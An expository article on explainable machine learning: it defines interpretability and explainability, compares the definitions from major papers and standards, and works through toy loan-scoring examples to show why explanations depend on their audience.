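# Explainable machine learning and its audiences: definitions, methods and how to sort them

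## Trained models, black boxes and explanations

Explainable machine learning is research on making the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case (the figures on a loan application, the brightness of each point in an x-ray) and returns an output, such as a score or a label. A developer chooses the function's general form, and a training algorithm then adjusts the many numbers left open until the outputs fit a collection of past examples reasonably well. The finished model may predict accurately even though nobody, including its developer, can say why it gave one output rather than another.

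That gap matters when people act on the output. Medical specialists need far more than a yes-or-no prediction to support a diagnosis, as Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions to the field. The gap can also hide mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a network for chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images. The word refers to the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's condition, so such a model may lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment.

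An explanation is information offered to make a model, or one of its outputs, understandable. Its audience is the people who receive it, each with their own knowledge and purpose. The audiences usually listed are developers, decision-makers, people affected by a decision, and outside auditors.

### What a deep network computes

A neural network is a model built from many small steps, known as units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

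$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit with one input and a bias of −10. Its output stays at zero until the input reaches 10, then rises by the same amount as the input. Without bends like this, a hundred layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

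Units stand in layers. The inputs enter the first layer, each layer passes its results to the next, and the last one produces the output. The layers in between are hidden layers, and a network with many of them is deep. With two hidden layers the whole function reads

$$f(x) = W_3\,\text{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, each $W$ is a table of weights and each $b$ is a list of biases. Training sets every entry in those tables and lists, which together make up the network's parameters. In 2019 Barredo Arrieta and colleagues spoke of hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and the largest networks have since gone far beyond the second figure.

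### A loan model with one hidden unit

A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a bank scores applicants on their income $x_1$ and their savings $x_2$, both zero or more, in units scaled so that the bank can compare them. The score is

$$f = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

and the bank approves the loan when $f$ is at least 0.8. Two applicants will come up again and again.

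| Applicant | Income $x_1$ | Savings $x_2$ | $1 - x_1 - x_2$ | Hidden unit after ReLU | Score $f$ | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | approval |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | refusal |

No bank uses this formula, and its weights are hand-picked rather than learned in training. Its shape comes from the research literature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-input version, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, and a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues drew behaves like the two-input version. Both groups wanted a function that rises and then goes flat. Here the score rises with income and savings until their sum reaches 1, and then more of either makes no difference. The flat part causes problems for several explanation methods.

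### Why the weights are not an explanation

The loan model has five parameters: a weight of −1 for each input and a bias of 1 going into the hidden unit, then a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 coming out of it. Even so few parameters are easy to misread. Earning more never counts against an applicant, even though income has a negative weight, because the output weight is also negative and reverses the effect. Income and savings have equal weights, but how much either one matters depends on the applicant. Adding 0.1 to B's savings raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, while adding 0.1 to A's leaves it at 1, because the hidden unit is on for B and off for A.

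Larger networks work the same way. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states the general result that a network of ReLUs divides the input space into regions and, within each region, computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The loan model has two regions, one where $f = x_1 + x_2$ and one where $f = 1$. Since each hidden unit can be on or off, $n$ units allow at most $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is two for the loan model and more than a billion for a network with thirty units. Some of these patterns never occur for any input, but a realistic network still has far too many regions for anyone to read through.

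Hidden units also have no predefined meaning. Networks are trained to produce accurate outputs, so a unit in the tenth layer need not represent anything a person would recognise, and a weight at that depth multiplies a number that is itself the result of thousands of earlier multiplications. Someone with the complete list of parameters could, given enough years, reproduce the network's output exactly with pencil and paper and still have no useful explanation to give a refused applicant.

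### Complexity and secrecy

People often call such a model a black box. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use the term for a system whose internal workings are opaque to an observer, who can follow its operation only through its inputs and outputs. According to Rudin, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to understand, as deep networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret.

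Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States were using widely in 2018 for bail and parole decisions. It estimates the risk that a person will be arrested again after release. By her account, experts designed it using surveys that cover more than 130 factors, and it is not a machine-learning model. Its documentation indicates that people could interpret it if the company published it. According to Rudin, the score does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she thinks many of them may not know this. Anyone who could see the formula would notice the omission at once.

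Publishing COMPAS would therefore remove its opacity, if she is right about its structure, whereas publishing a deep network would leave most of the difficulty in place. An outside investigator studying a complicated but open model at least knows the input variables and the form of the function, and can start analysing its parts, but with a secret model the investigator may not even be able to submit test cases. Some models are both complicated and secret, and Rudin points out that there is a commercial reason for this, because a simple formula is easy to reverse-engineer. If the bank kept its loan formula secret, for example, an applicant who saw the scores for a handful of trial applications could soon reconstruct it.

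A secret system is clear to the people who built it. Sokol and Flach argue that opacity caused by complexity also depends on the observer, and that its degree varies with the observer's mental capacity and background knowledge. They therefore see little sense in permanently labelling a model a "black box". Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, partly supports their view. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class it as transparent, but accept that non-experts may need extra help, such as a visualisation, to understand it.

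### Kinds of explanation

An intrinsic explanation comes from the model's own design. Rudin gives a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rule that applied explains the prediction. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, puts short decision trees and linear models with only a few inputs in the same class.

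A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The same chapter gives permutation feature importance as an example. In the loan case, an analyst would shuffle the savings figures among the applicants and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. If they become much worse, the model depends heavily on savings. The analyst doesn't need to examine the model's internal workings, and can use the method on both simple and opaque models.

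*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?" It adds that the distinction is not absolute, because some post-hoc methods try to uncover what particular parameters do, which is part of how the model works.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output. For example, B's income and savings add up to 0.5, which is 0.3 short of the threshold. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. In this case, the model adds income to savings and caps the total at 1, and the bank approves at 0.8 or more. *Methods Overview*, from a newer edition of the textbook, makes nearly the same distinction, with local methods for individual predictions and global methods for datasets. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues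 use "local" more loosely, for an explanation of some limited part of what the model does, not necessarily a single case.

All of these explain a model, and Rudin warns against taking them for explanations of the world. B's total fell short under the bank's formula, but that is not evidence that people who save more are more likely to repay.

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" describe models rather than explanations. Interpretability is how far people can understand a model as it stands. Explainability is a system's capacity to become understandable to an audience, with or without added tools. Researchers dispute both definitions, and some treat the words as synonyms.

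The remaining two terms describe the quality of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to its audience. An explanation can be plausible without being very faithful. Suppose the bank told people it lends to anyone with an income of at least 0.8. This rule sounds sensible and matches the model's decisions for A and B. But if a third applicant has an income of 0.4 and savings of 0.5, the model's score is 0.9 and the bank approves the loan, while the rule predicts a refusal. The rule fails here because it leaves out savings.

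Rudin argues that when a second model explains the first by imitating it, the explanation must be unfaithful to some degree, because nobody would need the original if the imitation were perfect. Close agreement on outputs is also weak evidence that the two models calculate them in the same way, since an imitation can reach nearly the same predictions from entirely different inputs. Her argument applies most strongly to imitations of a whole model. It applies less to a partial explanation, such as the statement that B fell 0.3 short of the threshold, which is exactly true.

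### From expert systems to DARPA

Researchers wanted machines to explain their results long before deep learning. In the 1970s they built expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules. One of these, MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Trained neural networks did not contain hand-written rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them. Sokol and Flach therefore call the recent surge of work a renaissance. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave the field a large push when it announced a programme on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in 2016. The programme aimed to produce models that are easier to explain but still predict well, and techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage the systems they work with. Barredo Arrieta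 and colleagues, who counted publications in the Scopus database in December 2019, date the spread of interest through the research community to 2017. Researchers did not adopt a common vocabulary as interest spread. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms, from "transparency" to "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably and without defining them precisely.

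## Definitions of explainability compared

Nearly every definition of explainability mentions understanding. Researchers disagree about whose understanding matters and whether an explanation has to be true, so a system can count as explainable under one definition but not another.

### Goals, dictionaries and doubts

David Gunning, who ran DARPA's programme, defined explainable artificial intelligence by what it should achieve. In the version that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote, it consists of machine-learning techniques that let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the AI systems they work with. Barredo Arrieta's group objects that this leaves out other reasons for wanting explanations, such as checking a model for fairness or looking for causes. Gunning also did not specify what an explanation is. But because he included the word "appropriately", an explanation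 that persuaded people to trust a bad model would not meet his definition.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from the Merriam-Webster dictionary and define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", which leaves the central word undefined. They are more exact about when people need an explanation. Developers cannot write some aims, such as fairness in lending, completely into the quantity that a training algorithm optimises, and explanations help people see the effects of this gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. They see no need for explanation where mistakes have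 no serious consequences or long use has shown that a system works, and their examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a single concept. He finds that papers give diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting it, and concludes that the word has no formal technical meaning. In the strictest sense he considers, a model is interpretable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range, since a minute and a week are four orders apart. Lipton also accepts explanations that reveal nothing about how a model works. A diagnostic system might point to similar past cases,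 which a doctor could learn from. People similarly explain their own decisions without describing what their brains did.

### Separating the model from the person

Murdoch and colleagues, in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), distinguish three measures. Predictive accuracy is how well the model predicts, for example on test data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships" that the model has learned. Relevancy concerns whether an interpretation gives insight "for a particular audience into a chosen problem", a phrase Sokol and Flach quote from the framework.

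Predictive and descriptive accuracy can differ. The false lending rule that ignored savings would have poor descriptive accuracy even if the bank's model predicted repayment perfectly. Choosing a simpler model tends to give high descriptive accuracy but may lower predictive accuracy, whereas a post-hoc method doesn't affect predictive accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) treats explainability and transparency as properties of a system, and interpretability as relative to an agent, usually a person. Explainability is how far the system can clarify "the cause of its decisions/outputs". Transparency is how much it reveals about its internal workings and training data. Interpretability is how far the agent gains and can use all this information. A highly explainable system can therefore be barely interpretable to a particular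 reader. The paper's definition of "system" includes the interface, documentation and training data as well as the model, so a bank could make its loan system more explainable by redesigning the screen its staff see.

Sokol and Flach give the role of the person even more weight, and summarise their definition in a formula:

$$\text{Explainability} = \underbrace{\text{Reasoning}\,(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Background Knowledge})}_{\text{understanding}}$$

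The vertical bar means "given", and the formula is a summary in symbols, not something to calculate. Either the explainer or the recipient reasons about transparent information from the system, in light of what the recipient already knows, to arrive at understanding. A linear model's coefficients, for instance, can be read directly, but the reader has to know whether the developer put the inputs on a common scale, and how correlations between inputs affect the coefficients, before drawing any conclusions from them. Sokol and Flach suggest questioning people, much as teachers examine pupils, to find out whether they have understood the explanation or can only recite it.

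### NIST and ISO/IEC

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainable systems through four principles. Under the first, Explanation, a system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes". This principle does not require the evidence to be correct or intelligible. The Meaningful principle adds that the intended consumers should be able to understand it, and Explanation Accuracy adds that it should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Under Knowledge Limits, a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. For example, a bird-species classifier given a picture of an apple could answer that it found no bird.

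Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a system can make a wrong decision and still correctly describe how it reached it. They also accept that accuracy and meaningfulness interact. A full account of the process may be useless to a layperson, and a short one may leave out details whose absence only a specialist would notice, so they allow the measure of accuracy to vary with the audience and the purpose.

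According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), the August 2020 draft principles called for systems to give evidence or reasons for "all their outputs" and explanations that "individual users" could understand. The final principles refer instead to "outputs and/or processes" and "intended consumer(s)". Both changes make compliance easier. A developer can satisfy the final version of the first principle by documenting how a system works, without giving a reason for any particular result. The developer also has some freedom to decide who the intended consumers are.

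In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published the first edition of TS 6254, a technical specification whose title covers "explainability and interpretability" together (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its stated subject is ways to achieve stakeholders' explainability objectives for the behaviours, outputs and results of models and systems. That is broader than explaining single decisions, and success depends on what a stakeholder is trying to do. The specification has separate clauses on ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and auditors to regulators and "AI subjects". Its classification of explanation needs begins with the "expertise profile of the targeted audience". An annex on limitations in a March 2025 draft also covered explanations that are too persuasive.

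The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Source and term | What someone explains | Where the property lies | Who judges success | Must the explanation be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning: explainable AI | AI systems in general | In the effect of techniques on users | Users, who should understand, trust and manage the system | Only by implication, because trust must be appropriate |
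| Doshi-Velez and Kim: interpretability | A machine-learning system | In the system, in relation to a human | An unspecified human | Not stated |
| Lipton: interpretability | The model's mechanism, or anything else useful about it | In the model, or in information added afterwards | No one in particular | Yes for transparency, not necessarily for post-hoc explanations |
| Murdoch and colleagues: interpretability | Relationships the model has learned | In the method and its results | An objective measure for accuracy, the audience for relevancy | Yes, as a matter of degree |
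| Tomsett and colleagues: explainability | The cause of an output | In the system | Not stated | By implication, because it must clarify the cause |
| Tomsett and colleagues: interpretability | The same, plus the system's workings and data | In the agent | The agent, by what they can use | Not stated |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: explainability | The model's functioning | In an exchange with an audience | The audience | Not stated in the final definition |
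| Sokol and Flach: explainability | A predictive system | In an exchange | A questioner who tests the recipient | In part, because the insights must come from the system |
| Phillips and colleagues: explainable AI | Outputs, processes or both | In the system, in relation to its consumers | Intended consumers for meaning, a separate measure for accuracy | Yes, under a principle of its own |

The last column is the most uneven. In their list of terms, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with an interface that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. But the definition they finally propose doesn't mention accuracy. It requires only that, given an audience, the system "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". A false account can meet this definition by being easy to understand, even if it never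 makes the model's functioning clear.

Other researchers avoid the problem by using a second word. Sokol and Flach report that Biran and McKeown reserved "explanation" for how a system arrives at its prediction and used "justification" for why people should believe the prediction is correct. A justification doesn't have to match what the system did. By this definition, a bank that gave applicants a sensible-sounding reason its model never used would be offering a justification, even if the bank called it an explanation.

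### Interpretability against explainability

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. In the same section, however, they define interpretability as an ability to explain, or to give the meaning "in understandable terms to a human". This definition is almost identical to Doshi-Velez and Kim's, and it conflicts with the passive description because explaining is active.

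The two versions give different results. A deep network with a good post-hoc explanation tool has low interpretability in the passive sense, because the network is hard to understand on its own. If the tool counts as part of the system, the system's ability to explain itself is high. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later return to the passive sense, saying that interpretability comes from the design of the model, and that sense fits the rest of their survey better.

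Tomsett and colleagues and Sokol and Flach use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite senses. For Tomsett and colleagues, explainability belongs to the system, and interpretability depends on what a person gains from it. For Sokol and Flach, interpretability is a property of the system, and explainability is the process that ends in a person's understanding. If an engineer reports that a model is "explainable but not interpretable", a reader who follows Tomsett and colleagues will conclude that the system gives reasons its audience can't use. A reader who follows Sokol and Flach will hardly be able to make sense of the report, because on their account a person can't understand unless the system conveys something that person can interpret.

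Definitions conflict in a similar way over post-hoc methods. Lipton writes of "post-hoc interpretability", which is close to a contradiction for Rudin because she reserves "interpretable" for models that provide their own explanations.

*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six works that equate interpretability with explainability and eight that separate them. It includes Lipton among the eight, yet its introduction gives him as an example of someone who uses the words interchangeably. Some of the confusion comes from borrowed definitions. Sokol and Flach cite "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" as Biran and Cotton's definition of explainability. Graziani and colleagues record the same phrase as the definition of interpretability given by Miller, who treats the words as synonyms.

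### A decision tree with 1,000 leaves

A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree with 1,000 leaves contains 999 questions, but if they are evenly arranged, each case goes through at most ten, because $2^{10} = 1024$. Hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind, even though anyone can follow how it decides a single case.

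Lipton noticed this difference and suggests that the ability to work through a model may come in two kinds, one that depends on the model's total size and one that depends on the computation needed for a single prediction. The big tree is too large to work through as a whole, but each prediction takes little computation. He adds that deep trees can be less transparent than compact neural networks. The loan model with one hidden unit, for example, is easier to grasp than the tree's 999 questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition doesn't settle the case, because it doesn't specify whether one decision or the whole model should be presented in understandable terms.

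Tomsett and colleagues' vocabulary describes this case better. A bank that publishes the tree and prints the path for every applicant has a transparent and explainable system. Its interpretability may be high for an analyst with software to search the tree but low for an applicant who wants to know what the bank generally looks for. In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, the complete tree has perfect descriptive accuracy but little relevancy for that applicant.

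Sokol and Flach think that a picture of a tree loses its explanatory power as the tree grows, because many people become unable to reason about it. They suggest letting an algorithm do the reasoning, for example by finding a neighbouring leaf, reached from the same final question, that has a different prediction. Suppose the final question for a refused applicant was whether their savings were at least 0.4, and the neighbouring leaf is an approval. The bank can then tell them that savings of 0.4 would have been enough, as long as no earlier question on the path also concerns savings and sends the higher figure down another branch.

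Small decision trees can also mislead people. According to Sokol and Flach, Bell and colleagues found in 2022 that people without technical expertise assumed the question at the top of a tree was about the most important attribute, which is not necessarily true.

Under the NIST principles, the path through a decision tree accurately explains one output, and whether it is meaningful depends on the consumer. An ordinary tree does worse on Knowledge Limits because it sends every case to some leaf, however strange the case, so it needs an extra check before it can decline to answer.

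### A scorecard kept secret from applicants

Suppose a lender awards one point for each of five facts about an applicant and lends to anyone with at least three points. Staff can work out the result on paper, but applicants learn only whether they got the loan.

The card is an ideal model in Lipton's strictest sense, because a person who has it can do the whole calculation in seconds. It also meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, since a loan officer is "a human". It meets Gunning's too, at least if read literally, because he refers to users, and the loan officer uses the system while the applicant doesn't. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the card is interpretable in the passive sense, and explainable to staff but not to applicants. Sokol and Flach would find that it gives applicants nothing to reason about. A system can therefore meet a definition that doesn't name the recipient without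 explaining anything to the people it affects.

The NIST wording is permissive. The card "contains" its reasons even if the lender never delivers them, and the lender can satisfy the Meaningful principle by naming its own staff as the intended consumers. An auditor who thinks applicants are the intended consumers will conclude from the same text that the lender has not satisfied the principle.

Lenders have a reason for secrecy. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that applicants who can interpret its system too well will game it. In Lipton's example from credit scoring in the United States, people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same as before, which raises their score without making them any more able to repay.

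The lender could make a partial disclosure, telling each refused applicant which facts earned no points while keeping the card itself private. In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, the system would then have some explainability with very little transparency. But a card this short would be about as easy to reconstruct as the bank's loan formula once a few applicants compared their letters.

### Attempts at a common vocabulary

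Graziani and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to end the dispute. They invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021, and their paper combines views from eight fields, including law, ethics, sociology and healthcare. They define an AI system as interpretable if its working principles and outcomes can be translated into language humans understand "without affecting the validity of the system". The idea comes from mathematical logic, where interpreting one formal theory in another means translating it so that every theorem stays valid.

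As written, this is a demanding standard of truth, but Graziani and colleagues relax it in some cases to admit approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. The secret scorecard would also pass, because it can be translated whether or not the lender ever releases a translation.

Graziani and colleagues also kept separate definitions for particular fields. In EU law, interpretability means supplying meaningful information about a system's underlying logic, significance and envisaged consequences, while in sociology it must involve a relationship of trust between human and machine. The paper compares the disagreement over "transparent" to how engineers and legislators think about a car. Engineers think of pistons and how the parts make up an engine, while legislators think of whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer. Graziani and colleagues say they do not want to impose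 one taxonomy over another, so their work serves more to translate terms between fields than to set a standard.

There is little sign that researchers have adopted Graziani and colleagues' proposal. Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, collected 19 papers on explainable AI in education and counted 15 distinct definitions. That count is slightly high, because three of the definitions are nearly the same sentence about methods that let "human experts" understand results, even though the field serves pupils. In the rest, authors disagree about what kind of thing explainable AI is. Some call it a set of techniques, one calls it an ability of machines, and another calls it a movement. The review is weak evidence about Graziani and colleagues' proposal in particular, because its search ended in August 2023, less than a year after they published.

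The ISO/IEC specification is a better candidate for a common reference because companies and auditors can cite it in contracts and procedures. But it is only about a year old, its use is voluntary, and there is no good evidence yet that researchers have changed their terms to match it.

Francisco Herrera, who co-wrote the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, still described a lack of "definitional cohesion" five years later. In *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he reviews dictionary entries for "transparent", "intelligible", "interpret" and "explain" and finds that they share the idea of understanding. He doubts that this settles much, because understanding a medical system means something different to its designer than to the doctor or the patient.

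## Why the audience enters the definition

Herrera's remark that a designer, a doctor and a patient understand a medical system differently goes back to the survey he co-wrote. In it, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start with a dictionary entry and arrive at an audience-relative definition in about a page. Their reasoning runs into problems that philosophers of science had already debated for decades.

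### From the dictionary to the audience

The Cambridge dictionary defines an explanation as "the details or reasons that someone gives" to make something "clear or easy to understand". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adapt this to machine learning by replacing "someone" with a model and "something" with the model's functioning. They point out that the result is ambiguous in two ways, because both which details or reasons to give and whether they are clear depend on the audience. To remove both ambiguities, they rewrite the definition to begin with the audience: "Given a certain audience, explainability refers to the details and reasons a model gives". Their final definition of explainable AI begins with the same condition.

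They overstate the dependence when they call it complete. The details of applicant B's refusal also depend on the bank's formula, which no audience can change. The dictionary entry also describes an aim, not a result. A teacher who explains fractions to a class that stays baffled has still given an explanation, just an unsuccessful one. The argument therefore needs a premise about success, and written out in full it runs as follows:

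1. An explanation succeeds only if its recipient comes to understand the thing explained.
2. Whether a recipient understands depends on what they already know and what they want to find out.
3. Audiences differ in knowledge and purpose.
4. So an explanation can succeed with one audience and fail with another, and its adequacy is relative to an audience.

Most people accept that audiences differ. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, add that people within one group differ too, since a novice developer may want something different from an expert. The premise that success requires understanding is more contentious. Langer and colleagues base their whole account on it. In their account, a method supplies information that helps someone understand the system, and this understanding serves that person's aim, such as checking fairness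 or deciding how far to trust the output. They found the expectation that explainability research will serve such aims in more than 100 publications, but only some of these included tests of it, so the account should be read as a proposal rather than a finding.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it allows explanations to fail with some audiences but doesn't rule out one that works for everyone.

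### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, came to a similar view about science. He treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a combination of three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that someone wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. His example is a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it is warped may want to know why this conductor warped rather than another one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. They may also want to know what events led to the warping, what conditions made it possible, or what function it serves. Similarly, "Why does the blood circulate?" has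 one answer about the heart pumping and another about tissues needing oxygen.

A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$", where $P_k$ is the topic and $X$ is its contrast class. The topic and $A$ must be true, the other members of $X$ must be false, and $A$ must bear the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrast class.

The audience also affects whether a question arises. Van Fraassen relates each question to a body of accepted theory and fact, $K$, which varies with the questioner and the audience. Suppose an applicant asks why the bank's model counted their age against them, but the model has no input for age. The question arises given what the applicant believes but not given what the bank knows, so the bank needs to correct the applicant's belief rather than answer the question.

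Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers, not by how much the audience likes it. He illustrates the comparison with a university that admits a smaller share of women than men. Each department admits women and men at about the same rate, but women apply more often to departments that reject more people. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why Janet didn't get in, but once we know that she applied to the history department, her sex adds nothing to the explanation. Someone might still find the original answer more satisfying, but it is the worse one. Van Fraassen admits that he has no formula for combining these criteria and that he is less confident in this part of his theory than in his analysis of questions.

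Research on how people explain things to each other fits his account reasonably well. Sokol and Flach draw on Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which found that people prefer contrastive explanations, the kind that say why one thing happened rather than another. Miller also found that people explain selectively, picking one or two causes from a long list. The causes of B's refusal include B's figures, the weights, the threshold and the bank's appetite for risk. Whoever explains the refusal has to choose among them, and the audience's question is an obvious basis for that choice.

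### Three questions about applicant B

B has an income of 0.3 and savings of 0.2. The model adds these to get a score of 0.5, and the bank approves scores of 0.8 or higher. Three people could ask for an explanation and each mean something different.

| Who asks | Topic | Contrast | What counts as a reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant B | The bank refused B | The bank approved B | Something B could change | With the same income, savings of 0.5 would have been enough |
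| Loan officer | The bank refused B | The bank refused A | Figures on the two applications | B's income and savings total 0.5, A's total 1.5, and the bank requires 0.8 |
| Developer | B's score was 0.5 | B's score was 1 | Steps in the calculation | The hidden unit was on for B and took 0.5 off the maximum score |

All three answers are true. The developer's answer would be no use to B, even if B were a software engineer who understood it fully, because it doesn't tell B how to get a loan. An explanation can therefore fail an audience not only by using terms they can't follow but also by answering a question they didn't ask, which plainer language doesn't fix.

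### Logistic regression for two readers

The terms cause most of the trouble in logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with an estimate of the probability $p$ that an applicant will repay:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2 + 4x_1 + 4x_2$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of repayment, the chance that the applicant repays divided by the chance that they don't. For B, the right-hand side is $-2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0$, so the odds are even and $p$ is 0.5. For A, the right-hand side is 4, so $p$ is about 0.98.

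A statistician can read the model at a glance. An extra 0.1 of income adds 0.4 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. This raises B's probability of repaying from 50% to about 60%, and A's from 98.2% to 98.8%. But a layperson who hears that the odds go up by 49% may well conclude that the applicant is 49% more likely to repay.

Because readers differ in this way, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call logistic regression transparent but allow that a non-expert audience may need added help. But their summary table lists post-hoc analysis of logistic regression as "not needed". That is right for the statistician, and it shows how easily researchers stop considering the audience when they sort models by type.

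They also cite an experiment in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies, which are counts such as "50 out of 100 applicants". This is good evidence that a clear calculation doesn't guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that different audiences need different explanations, because the experiment compared two formats rather than experts and laypeople.

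Even a statistician who follows the calculation perfectly may draw a false conclusion about borrowers. The coefficients partly reflect differences between people that the model's variables don't measure, so it is risky to compare coefficients across models with different variables, or across groups or periods.

The bank could tell B that the model predicts that about 50 out of 100 applicants with these figures will repay, that the bank wants at least 80, and that another 0.35 of income or savings would be enough. The statistician could work this out from the equation, but B probably couldn't.

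### Explanation as an objective relation

Some philosophers would say instead that B and the statistician have the same explanation, but only one of them understands it. This view goes back at least to 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. Their account concerns logical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts such approaches with ordinary language philosophy, which emphasises how people use explanations to communicate with each other.

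Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply Hempel's model to an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network's classification can be deduced from all its weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the output is the most probable class. A more complex network requires a longer deduction, but on this view it is no less explainable. The explanation is harder to understand, which Erasmus and colleagues treat as a separate matter. They point out that students often explain things they don't understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly accepts the full record of a network's calculations as a valid explanation, but not a good one, because it is extremely complex and treats every input separately.

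The position of Erasmus and colleagues is coherent, but their concept of interpretation still involves the audience. They define interpretation as the process of turning one explanation into a more understandable one, and they accept that understanding depends on more than the explanation itself. A bank could not satisfy refused applicants by giving them a printout of the model's weights. People who ask for explainable AI are nearly always asking for interpretation in this sense, so much of the disagreement is about which word to use.

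There is also a substantive disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* identifies. Traditional theorists, including Hempel and Wesley Salmon, agreed that an explanation might enlighten a physicist and baffle a layperson. They could also accept that people's interests determine which fact they want explained. The controversial claim is that interests still affect what explains what even after the question is fully stated.

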